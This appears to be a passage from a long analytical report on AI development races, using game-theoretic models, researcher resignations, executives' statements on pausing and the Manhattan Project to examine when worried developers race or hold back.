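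The most widely noticed departure was Jacob Coxon's in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Coxon decided to leave the industry altogether. Coxon resigned about two months before a block of Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), and so gave up money by leaving. The posts announcing the resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

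A move like Leike's makes the old employer less worried on average and the new one more worried, which widens the gap between optimistic and pessimistic developers. An exit like Coxon's makes the whole field more optimistic on average.

These effects are probably small. Suppose a company's staff put the risk at 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone above 40% left, about 16% of the staff would go, and the average among the rest would fall to 27%. If only a tenth of those people left, the average would fall by about a quarter of a point. The second case looks closer to reality, since more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for tools to slow development, but few have resigned publicly over the risk. A few resignations could still matter if the people who left were the ones who would have objected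 to a particular release.

Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave a reason to doubt that departures have left optimists in charge. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). If companies steadily lost their most worried people, those who stayed and rose would probably be the least concerned. This is one insider's impression, but Coxon's account is consistent with it. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. Public statements may therefore make leaders look more optimistic than they are.

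Worried employees have several reasons to stay. Huxiu lists the beliefs that they can do more good by supervising the work than by leaving, and that their company is more careful than its competitors. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would stop work only if certain conditions were met. If one condition were that enough others had signed, a worried researcher could commit to stopping without simply making room for a less worried replacement.

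### Confidence in one's own care

The history of the leading developers is hard to explain by selection for low risk estimates alone. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both warned publicly about superintelligent machines before they helped found OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company that, as Nolan notes, has long presented itself as the one most concerned with safety. They said they were entering the field to make it safer.

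Such founders may have been selected for confidence in their own carefulness. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, says in Nolan's report that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but race because they think no rival would act as responsibly. This is consistent with OpenAI's staff underestimating the danger and Anthropic's staff underestimating only their own contribution to it.

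Outsiders may not share a developer's view of how careful it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) accused Anthropic of racing to develop self-improving AI, the kind of race its founders had hoped to prevent. The institute campaigns against such development, so its criticism doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. But a developer can be more careful than its rivals and still overestimate how much its care reduces the danger.

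In the running example, the risk was the same whichever developer raced. If a developer thinks it is safer than its rival, the relevant belief when the rival holds back is the developer's estimate of the risk from its own racing. The table gives invented answers from three groups to a question about two companies, X and Y.

| Who answers | Risk if only X races | Risk if only Y races |
|---|---|---|
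| Researchers outside both companies | 30% | 30% |
| Staff of X, if entry selects for low estimates of the danger | 15% | 15% |
| Staff of X, if entry selects for confidence in their own care | 15% | 30% |

In both versions, X's staff put the risk from their own racing below the 21% threshold, so X would race even if Y held back. An observer therefore can't tell from X's behaviour which kind of selection has occurred, and can't tell from an overall risk estimate either if it doesn't specify who builds the system. If asked about a race that either company was equally likely to win, the confident staff might answer 22.5%, which is above the threshold and would make X look willing to hold back.

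An anonymous survey could help distinguish selection for optimism about the technology from developers' confidence in their own care. It would ask the table's question of staff at several developers and comparable researchers elsewhere. If staff gave lower estimates than the outside researchers for every developer, that would point to selection for optimism. If they matched the outsiders' estimates for rivals and gave lower ones only for their own employer, confidence in their own care would be the better explanation. Some of that confidence could be justified, but if the staff of every company rated their own as the safest, most of them would be wrong.

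Researchers would also need to survey people before they joined, including those who turned down offers, and again a year later. A gap that existed before they started work would be evidence of selection, while one that appeared afterwards would suggest that colleagues, company culture or the value of their shares had changed employees' minds. Surveying people who had left would help too. Someone who quit because they had come to fear the technology should have raised their risk estimate for every developer, whereas someone who had lost faith in their employer should have raised it mainly for that company.

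## Will a worried developer hold back when its rivals are not worried?

Whatever mix of optimists and pessimists ends up in a race, the pessimists have to decide what to do about the optimists. Suppose that in the running example an optimist puts the risk at 15%, a pessimist puts it at 30%, and each knows the other's estimate. (Doubt about how worried a rival is would complicate the choice further.)

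Both developers race, like the pair at 10% and 30%. The optimist puts the risk below the racing threshold of 21%, so it races whatever the pessimist does. Knowing this, the pessimist expects a payoff of 0.05 from racing and −0.23 from holding back, so it races too.

Greater worry wouldn't make the pessimist hold back. Even if it put the risk at 90%, it would expect −0.85 from racing and −0.89 from holding back. This odd result depends on the assumption that the fastest developer alone determines the risk, so a second racer adds no danger.

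### How much danger does a second racer add?

Suppose instead that each racer's system can fail independently of the other's, with probability p. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − p)², which for the pessimist is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The pessimist now believes that joining the race would raise the total risk from 30% to 51%. Its expected payoff from racing is

0.5 × 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.265.

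The worried developer holds back because its payoff from doing so, −0.23, is better than its payoff from racing. The two choices are equally good when 1.5(1 − p)² = 1.1(1 − p), where p is the risk the developer believes in, so it holds back when p is above about 27%. Its optimistic rival then races alone and collects the larger share of the prize if nothing goes wrong.

Roussel and colleagues make a third assumption, that only the winner's level of care matters. We can apply it to the running example by treating each developer's share as its chance of winning the whole prize. A cautious developer then has a 10% chance of beating a racing rival, and there is no catastrophe if it does. The pessimist would cut the risk from 30% to 27% by holding back. That is too little to make up for its lower chance of winning, so it races.

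The table shows how likely a developer must think a catastrophe is before it holds back while a rival races. L is the further loss from a catastrophe, on a scale where the prize is worth 1.

| What sets the risk | Holds back above, if L = 1 | Holds back above, if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest developer | Never | Never |
| The winner | 67% | 29% |
| Each racer separately | 27% | 4% |

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a worried developer holds back if the fastest developer sets the risk, but it matters a great deal under the other two assumptions. Under either of those, a pessimist that puts the risk at 30% and considers catastrophe nine times as bad as the prize is good would hold back.

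### When the shared loss cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the result in the table's first row by a different route. In its model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, called the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

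leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore deploys whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

With invented values of I = 10, D = 100 and π = 70%, a state will deploy once AGI is worth more than about 14, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 57. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Raising D to 900 moves the top of the range to 400 and leaves the bottom at 14, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy against their own interests.

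The algebra is sound, but the comparison leaves out the option of both states waiting, since somebody deploys now whether a state leads or follows. In the same model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so a joint delay would reduce the danger to both. The paper defends the omission by arguing that once a race is under way, a state should treat its rival's acceleration as given. This is reasonable for a pessimist facing an optimist who will race regardless, but much less so when the rival is also a pessimist and might be glad to wait.

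The loss no longer cancels out if the leader alone bears part of it. The paper proposes a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. Sharing the prize would also help. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower 43% of the value would raise the point of deployment from 14 to 100, where deployment starts to benefit the two states combined.

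### Which assumption fits AI?

The assumption that the fastest developer sets the risk fits best if the main danger is the first system capable of escaping human control, because a second such system may add little risk. It also fits if rivals train their systems in similar ways, because the systems would then tend to share the same flaws. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger at any given state of safety research depends only on the most capable system.

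Treating each developer's risk as separate is more realistic if developers differ in their methods and safeguards, because each new system is then another chance for something to go wrong. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models international technology races in which each deployment of an immature technology carries its own chance of a disaster that harms both sides. The winner's caution would be decisive only if the race ended with the first success. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would bring back the danger that the winner had avoided.

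The risks are probably partly shared and partly separate. The pessimist in the running example decides by how much its own entry adds to the total risk. With L = 1, it holds back only if joining would raise the risk from 30% to at least 49%. Completely independent failures would raise it to 51%, so a modest overlap between the two systems' flaws would be enough to make the pessimist join. With L = 9, it holds back if joining would raise the risk to at least 33%.

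For a developer that considers catastrophe far worse than losing, a rival's decision to race is not enough reason to race too. The developer must also believe that its own participation adds almost nothing to the danger.

### Slowing down from the front

The developers in the running example are evenly matched. Caution can accomplish more when the cautious developer is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm in the lead can reduce the danger by slowing down, but a firm that is level with or behind a relentless rival can't.

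Whether the leader wants to slow down depends on how the danger compares with the growth it gives up. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own system improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's system improves. A pacing firm keeps its system level with safety research, which advances at a fraction g of full racing speed. Each firm loses (1 − g)(α − β) in growth if both pace, but a firm that paces alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it at the full rate.

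These two values are the model's cutoffs. Only racing is stable below the lower one, either racing or pacing can be stable between them, and only pacing is stable above the higher one. If α is 40% a year, β is 20% and g is one half, all invented numbers, the cutoffs are disaster rates of 10% and 20% a year. A permanent race isn't stable above 20% because a leader would do better to slow down even if its rival never did.

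A leader loses very little by slowing down alone when the danger is near the upper cutoff. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is at 90% of that cutoff. A leader that paces itself until its relentless rival catches up gets 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit, while one that races from the start gets 0.3448 times that rate, about 1.5% more.

Even above the upper cutoff, a worried leader holds back against an unworried rival only temporarily, because it can't keep its lead. Once the rival catches up, slowing down no longer reduces the danger and only costs the leader money, so the leader races again.

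Roussel and colleagues find a stronger version of the same effect. They sort races between two states into four "worlds", according to which combinations of choices are stable:

| World | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

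Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of losing control if a racing state wins. They chose this figure after looking at surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 15% is their own judgement and does not come directly from any survey.

The Subversion world is the most relevant to a worried developer. Suppose the winner takes all, and the frontrunner would have a 90% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a laggard that races while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The frontrunner still has a 67% chance, and its pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%. Pausing is worthwhile for the frontrunner if losing control is at least about as bad as winning is good. The laggard joins the pause only if losing control is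 at least about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those values, one state pauses and the other races even though they fear catastrophe equally, so a developer's restraint doesn't prove that it is more worried than its rivals.

Pausing alone is easier when the race is less predictable. Doubling Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race. For evenly matched states, this lowers the threshold for pausing alone from about 8.9 times the value of victory to about 2.2 times.

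### When a laggard gambles

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues ask when a state that is behind will deploy a technology before learning to use it safely. In their model, two states gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the enmity between the states.

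A laggard cuts corners if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise it waits until it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare laggards to runners. A runner far behind gives up, and one who is level hopes to win fairly, but one who is somewhat behind may see cheating as the only way to win. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how desperate it was to begin with.

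In one worked example, a cautious deployment carries a 1% risk of disaster. If the laggard's current technology has a 10% chance of settling the contest one way or the other, both states can wait until the technology is fully safe, provided that losing is no more than a fifth as bad as a disaster. A laggard that fears disaster more meets this condition more easily, because losing seems less bad by comparison.

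Fear of a catastrophe can also make a leading developer race faster. If it expects an unworried rival behind it to deploy something dangerous, it can prevent that by winning first. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders sometimes take more risk for this reason. The motive disappears when they change their model so that an accident hurts only the state that caused it.

### When rivals place themselves in different regions

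These models mostly assume that competitors agree on how great the danger is. If they disagree, each can believe that a different region of the same model describes their race. The examples below extend the models to this case, again with invented numbers. None of the papers works out these examples.

Suppose the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model are disaster rates of 10% and 20% a year. An optimist who puts the rate at 5% thinks that only racing makes sense. A pessimist who puts it at 15% would pace if the optimist did, but knows that the optimist won't, so both race. A pessimist who puts it at 25% would slow down while ahead and race once the optimist caught up. The average of 5% and 25% is 15%, a rate at which firms that agreed could have paced together, but each firm acts on its own estimate.

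The pattern is similar for evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all race, where the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of victory. An unworried state that considers losing control as bad as victory is good will race. A rival that considers it five times as bad also races, though it would prefer a joint pause. A rival that considers it ten times as bad pauses alone. But the unworried state then wins about 82% of the time, so the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

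Disagreement about the risk makes pacing harder to sustain even when both sides are willing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide their progress for a fixed time before deploying a new system. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 30% a year, a firm that puts the disaster rate at a constant 15% will keep pacing if cheating would be discovered within about three years. For a firm that puts it at 12%, the limit is about 13 months. An agreement between these two firms would need inspections frequent enough to meet the shorter limit.

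Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on systems that a company has built but not released. This would help if both firms were in the middle region. It wouldn't restrain an optimistic firm that thought the danger was below the lower cutoff, because that firm would race even if its rival could see everything it did.

### Staying in the race to influence it

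Many worried developers also say they should race because somebody has to be at the front, and it had better be someone careful. A leading developer can set safety standards that others may adopt, has more influence with governments, and may prevent a more reckless rival from winning.

*Strategic Preemption* collects versions of this argument from three chief executives. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk has presented xAI as a correction to the failings of OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman has said that releasing systems step by step lets society adjust, and that AI led by the United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

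The paper adds this motive to its model by letting a state believe that its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. The state's advantage from leading then grows by

D × (π for its own system − π for its rival's),

which the paper calls the saviour premium. With I = 10 and D = 100 as before, suppose a state gives its own system a 75% chance of being aligned and its rival's 70%. The premium is 5, and it lowers the value at which the state will deploy from 13 to 7. If D is 900, the premium is 45, which is more than the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy AGI even if it had no economic value. The state that fears catastrophe most is now in the greatest hurry, on the strength of a five-point difference that it may have imagined.

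The opposing argument is that each serious competitor makes the others go faster. In Polborn's model, for example, every developer loosens its restrictions to match the least careful one. A worried developer that stays in the race may therefore cause more danger through its rivals' reactions than it prevents through its own care.

The worse a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more good influence it needs to justify taking part. In the running example, if the two developers' risks are independent, the pessimist's entry raises the total risk from 30% to 51%. With L = 1, entry is worthwhile if the pessimist's influence brings the total below 49%, a reduction of only about two percentage points. With L = 9, the total has to fall below 33%, a reduction of 18 points.

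If the fastest developer sets the risk, the pessimist adds no risk directly by joining, but its competition may still push the optimist to go faster. With L = 9, an increase of three points would make staying out the better choice. The two arguments therefore differ on how much a developer's presence changes what its rivals do, which researchers could in principle study.

There is some evidence that leading companies speed each other up. In a World Economic Forum discussion in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described bringing a start-up's intensity back to the company to regain the lead. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, noted that OpenAI, which had seemed to be ahead a year earlier, had since declared a "code red". These examples concern products, however, and don't show that either company became less careful.

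It also doesn't show what would happen if one company left. If several strong developers are already competing closely, one leaving might change the pace very little. The case against taking part is stronger for a company about to start competition in a new area, or for a leader whose advances set everyone else's targets. The case for taking part to gain influence is strongest for a developer whose rivals have copied its safety practices.

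### Offers to pause if everyone else does

At the same event, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei, who expected faster progress than Hassabis, replied, "I prefer your timelines," and wished for five to ten years to prepare. Beddoes pointed out that Anthropic could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he argued, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work it out.

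Hassabis went further in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg that week. Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. His answer, reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), began "I think so." But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. This amounts to assuming that the fastest developer sets the risk. If developers' risks are even partly separate, a pause by some of them would be of some use.

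According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, the executives were admitting that they were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Their statements fit an assurance game equally well, because in both games everyone prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. In the running example, a developer at 10% could sincerely call for a universal pause and still break it if it could do so unpunished, whereas a developer at 30% would keep to it as long as its rival did.

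Chang came close to separating the two cases by asking about a situation in which the others were already willing. But advocating a pause that binds everyone is easier than holding back while free to race. The journalist Robert Wright, whom New Savanna quotes, said the pledge was easy to make because nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. Amodei's confidence about reaching an understanding with Hassabis is slightly stronger evidence of an assurance game because it concerned a specific rival, but it too depended on a condition that neither of them controlled.

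A more informative offer would specify what event triggers a slowdown and who decides that it has happened. Hassabis moved in that direction in July 2026. According to Semafor, he proposed that developers give new models to a US standards body 30 days before launch, and suggested that the frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light.

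## What happens when developers misjudge how worried their rivals are?

An offer to slow down if everyone else does can lead to a slowdown only if rivals believe it. So far in this report, the optimist and the pessimist have mostly known each other's estimates of the risk. Real developers have to guess them from public statements, leaks and each other's behaviour, and a wrong guess can start a race even when no developer wants one.

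### How much trust restraint takes

In the running example, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% may not know what its rival will do. If the rival holds back, the developer gains 0.17 by holding back too (0.50 instead of 0.33). If the rival races, the developer loses 0.28 by holding back (−0.23 instead of 0.05). If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the developer does better by holding back when 0.17q is greater than 0.28(1 − q). This requires the developer to be at least 62% sure that its rival will hold back.

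For any believed risk p above the racing threshold, the condition is

q > 0.4(1 − p) ÷ 1.5p.

A developer that puts the risk at 50% needs to be only 27% sure. The required confidence also falls steeply if L, the further loss from a catastrophe, is large.

| Believed risk | Trust needed if L = 1 | Trust needed if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Races whatever it expects | 38% |
| 20% | Races whatever it expects | 17% |
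| 30% | 62% | 10% |
| 50% | 27% | 4% |

Suppose that both developers put the risk at 30%, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other puts it at only 10%. A rival who puts it at 10% would race regardless, so neither developer can be more than 60% sure that the other will hold back. This is just short of the 62% needed to make holding back worthwhile, so both race, and each has an expected payoff of 0.05. If each had known the other's real estimate, they could both have held back and got 0.50.

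Both developers can end up racing even when only one of them is unsure how worried the other is. Suppose Developer A knows that Developer B puts the risk at 30%, but B thinks there is a 40% chance that A puts it at 10%. B races because of this doubt, and A, which can foresee this, races too, even though it knows how worried B is.

### Fear between states that want only security

Political scientists have long studied this problem as the security dilemma. Weapons that a state builds to protect itself look like a threat to its neighbours, which then arm too. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that rational states can fall into the resulting spirals of suspicion, which some writers had blamed on psychological bias. In the model, a state doesn't know whether its rival is greedy or merely wants security, or how greedy the rival thinks it is. A military build-up is sound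 evidence of greed, so fear can grow even if everyone reads the evidence correctly.

Restraint takes less trust if one side can go first and the other can see it. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) compares simultaneous and sequential versions of the dilemma, and its reasoning carries over to the running example. Suppose one of the developers at 30% slows down in a way it can't secretly reverse, and its rival then decides what to do. The rival will follow only if it is worried, so going first is worthwhile if the developer is at least 38% sure that it is. This is lower than the 62% needed when both choose at once, because a cautious rival would now see the developer racing and race too, rather than being caught off guard. The two developers who were each 60% sure that the other was worried could escape their race this way.

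The rival might misread the slowdown, for example by mistaking a delayed release for a sign of secret work on something bigger. If the rival misreads it 10% of the time, the developer that slows down first has to be at least 43% sure of the rival. If misreadings are more frequent than about 38%, slowing down first requires more trust than both slowing down at once.

Kydd also explains how a state can show that its intentions are good by refraining from building weapons. This persuades its rival only if a greedy state would be unwilling to do the same, so the state has to give up enough to be convincing without putting itself in too much danger.

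The running example has the same property if the developers play it twice and add up the payoffs. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% should hold back in the first round if it is at least 31% sure that its rival is equally worried, because what it learns will help it in the second. A developer that puts the risk at 10% could pretend to be worried in the first round and then race in the second, but this is worthwhile only if it is more than 71% sure that its rival is worried. When developers' confidence that their rival is worried falls between 31% and 71%, only a worried developer would hold back in the first round, so holding back proves that it is worried.

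Kydd later concluded that tragic spirals, in which both sides want peace, are probably a small share of real conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree about cases in which two sides deal with each other repeatedly and can misread each other's moves. In their model, a developer that knows its rival has misread a delayed release can try again, and two peaceful sides eventually learn to trust each other. A developer that doesn't know will mistake its rival's speeding up for unprovoked aggression, and the conflict can become permanent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such conflicts can remain fairly likely even when misreadings are extremely rare, so rivals have good reason to tell each other what they think they have seen.

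### How a few determined racers can infect everyone

Mutual fear can also grow from a very small chance of meeting a hostile rival. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models states that each know their own cost of arming but not their rival's. A few states have such low costs that they would arm whatever their rivals did. A state that is nearly indifferent about arming does so because it might be facing one of them. A state with slightly higher costs then arms because its rival could be either of these types, and the same reasoning spreads to states with still higher costs.

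This can happen in the running example too. Suppose each developer knows only that its rival's believed risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 40%. About 5% of such rivals are below the 21% threshold and certain to race. Developers just above the threshold need to be more than 95% sure that their rival will hold back, so they race too, which brings the share that race to 10%. Repeating this step raises the share to 14%, 18%, 23%, 29%, 36%, 48%, 69% and finally 100%. Even a developer that believes the risk is 40%, and would hold back if it were 40% sure that its rival would too, ends up racing. Yet 95% of the possible rivals would have preferred mutual restraint.

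The contagion depends on a supply of borderline cases. In Baliga and Sjöström's model it reaches everyone if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every cost c,

where F(c) is the share of states whose cost of arming is c or less, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. If there is a wide enough gap between the hostile states and the rest, the condition fails. In the running example, suppose 5% of rivals put the risk at 10% and the others put it somewhere between 30% and 50%. Every worried developer is then 95% sure that its rival is worried too and needs to be at most 62% sure, so restraint is possible again.

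Contagion also can't start if one side's preferences are common knowledge. If everybody knew that Developer A put the risk at 35%, A would need to be only about 50% confident in B's restraint to hold back, and it could be that confident as long as determined racers were rare. B could then rely on A to hold back. So a single developer that proved it was worried might be enough to prevent this kind of race.

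### When talk helps

A developer can't easily prove that it is worried just by saying so, because every developer wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. A developer that puts the risk at 10% would claim to be worried if that made its rival hold back, because it could then race alone and get a payoff of 0.71 instead of 0.35. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find that talk can nearly eliminate an arms race that would otherwise be certain.

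In their solution, peaceful and determined states send a friendly message, while borderline states send a hostile one. If both messages are hostile, each state knows the other is borderline, and neither arms. If one is friendly and the other hostile, both states arm. If both are friendly, peaceful states hold back and determined ones arm. A borderline state is willing to send a hostile message because it cares most about matching its rival's choice, and the message removes any doubt about what that choice will be. Since borderline states identify themselves this way, a friendly message comes from a peaceful state or, rarely, a determined one, and the contagion can't spread because neither state in a friendly exchange is borderline.

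The solution works only if determined racers are rare. They may not be rare in AI, because half the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or lower. A developer who puts it at 5% is far below the 21% threshold, but slightly above the 4% threshold that applies if catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good. Talk is therefore much more likely to work among developers who consider catastrophe far worse than losing.

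### Racing to ruin

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, these firms advance at a fixed speed and cannot restart once they stop. The disaster rate depends on the more advanced of the two systems and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep earning from what they have built.

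Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh find an upper limit on how far the race can go by imagining a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. This firm keeps going as long as pulling ahead alone would raise its profit faster than the disaster rate. Its rival keeps going too, so it always overestimates what it will gain. Rational firms never go further than this mistaken firm would. When they reach its stopping point, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, because going on alone is no longer worth the danger. Before that point, the rival might carry on alone. Rational firms also go at least as far as a monopolist would.

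Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm's profit grows at 50% a year from its own progress and shrinks at 25% a year from its rival's. The disaster rate starts at 10% a year and grows at 40% a year. The firms would do best to stop together after about 2.3 years, when the disaster rate reaches 25%. In equilibrium they stop after about 4 years, when it reaches 50%. Competition therefore roughly doubles the chance of a disaster before they stop, from 31% to 63%.

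A firm may also learn late that its rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the growth rates are the same, the discount rate is 10% and the disaster rate is constant at 100%. If the unit of time is a year, disaster would end a continuing race after one year on average. When news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, both firms racing forever is a stable outcome. With faster news, they always stop eventually, but each would rather the other stopped first, so they may go too far. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. The 15-year limit is so long because the disaster rate is so high; at a rate of 60%, it would be 7 years.

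Finally, each firm may doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that never stops "crazy", though an optimist who saw almost no danger would behave the same way. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. The table uses the same example with an average delay of two years.

| Trust that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
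|---|---|
| Below 9% | Always race until disaster strikes |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race until disaster strikes, depending on what each expects |
| Above 17% | Become less likely to race forever as trust rises (at 50% trust, the chance is at most 4%) |

These requirements are low for the same reason the 15-year limit is long. With a disaster rate of 60%, the firms would always race to disaster if their trust were below about 38%.

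Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse at first. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes four years on average, two rational firms can stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof. If it takes only one year, each firm loses little by waiting for confirmation, so each would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, and neither stops. When the average delay falls to six months, stopping first starts to be worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow. Even with instant news, the chance that both race forever could be as high as about a third.

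A monitoring scheme that moderately shortened the delay could therefore do harm when rivals hardly trust each other. This applies only in a fairly narrow band of low trust, so I would not treat it as an argument against monitoring in general. It also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms can restart, the upper limit on the race no longer holds, although the threat of restarting might also lead them to stop earlier.

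### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the best-known race against a rival that wasn't really racing. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies wrongly inferred from fragments of intelligence that Germany was trying to build a bomb, and that fear of the worst case drove them to build one first. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme.

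The Allies' fear was reasonable at the time. HistoryNet notes that Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States, and had quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful for reactors, after the Allies attacked it. The Allies also didn't need to think a German bomb was likely, because when losing a race would be disastrous, even a small chance that the rival is racing can justify joining it.

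Better intelligence might have corrected the mistake sooner. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942, a source at the Norwegian plant had told the British that its heavy water was going to just two addresses, at least one of them purely academic, and that the British didn't share this. But this information could hardly have ruled out a larger programme elsewhere. Later, the Americans sent the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far Germany had got. Two Italian physicists told its investigators that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, as the Nuclear Museum also reports. By November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

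The United States continued the project anyway and dropped two atomic bombs on Japan nine months later. By then the project had other purposes, so correcting the belief that had launched it did not stop it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when it became clear that there was no German bomb, but few colleagues followed.

Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) says the project was kept secret mainly so the Germans wouldn't find out about it. Hiding a project may stop a rival from speeding up, but rivals who hide everything can't reassure each other.

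The case is only a partial parallel to AI. The Allies misjudged how hard Germany was trying, but there is no sign that they misjudged how much the Germans feared a shared catastrophe. Either mistake can have the same effect, though, because a developer's decision to race depends on what it expects its rival to do.

### Rivals wrongly thought cautious

Britain had made the opposite mistake about Germany a few years earlier. Baliga and Sjöström describe the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% the size of Britain's. The British knew that Hitler's strength was hard to assess but thought that trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler signed the accord without intending to keep it. In 1912, by contrast, when Britain tried to talk Germany out of a battleship race, the openly hawkish German response left little doubt about Germany's intentions.

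In the running example, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and is 80% sure its rival is also a pessimist will hold back. If the rival turns out to be an optimist, the developer's payoff is −0.23, compared with 0.05 if it had raced. Its mistake doesn't make catastrophe more likely, since the optimist would have raced anyway. If each racer adds its own danger, the mistake reduces the total risk from 51% to 30% by the pessimist's estimate.

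Mistaken fear is worse for bystanders than misplaced trust. Suppose two developers each put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 30%. If they race only because they doubt each other, they raise the risk from zero to 30%. A bystander who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would therefore want developers to trust each other more readily than is in the developers' own interests. But bystanders may also care who wins, and misplaced trust gives the advantage to the developer least worried about the danger. Events after the 1935 accord show how harmful that can be when the trusted rival is hostile.

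### What Washington and Beijing say

The United States could be repeating the mistake it made about the German bomb. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans believe a race is already under way. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

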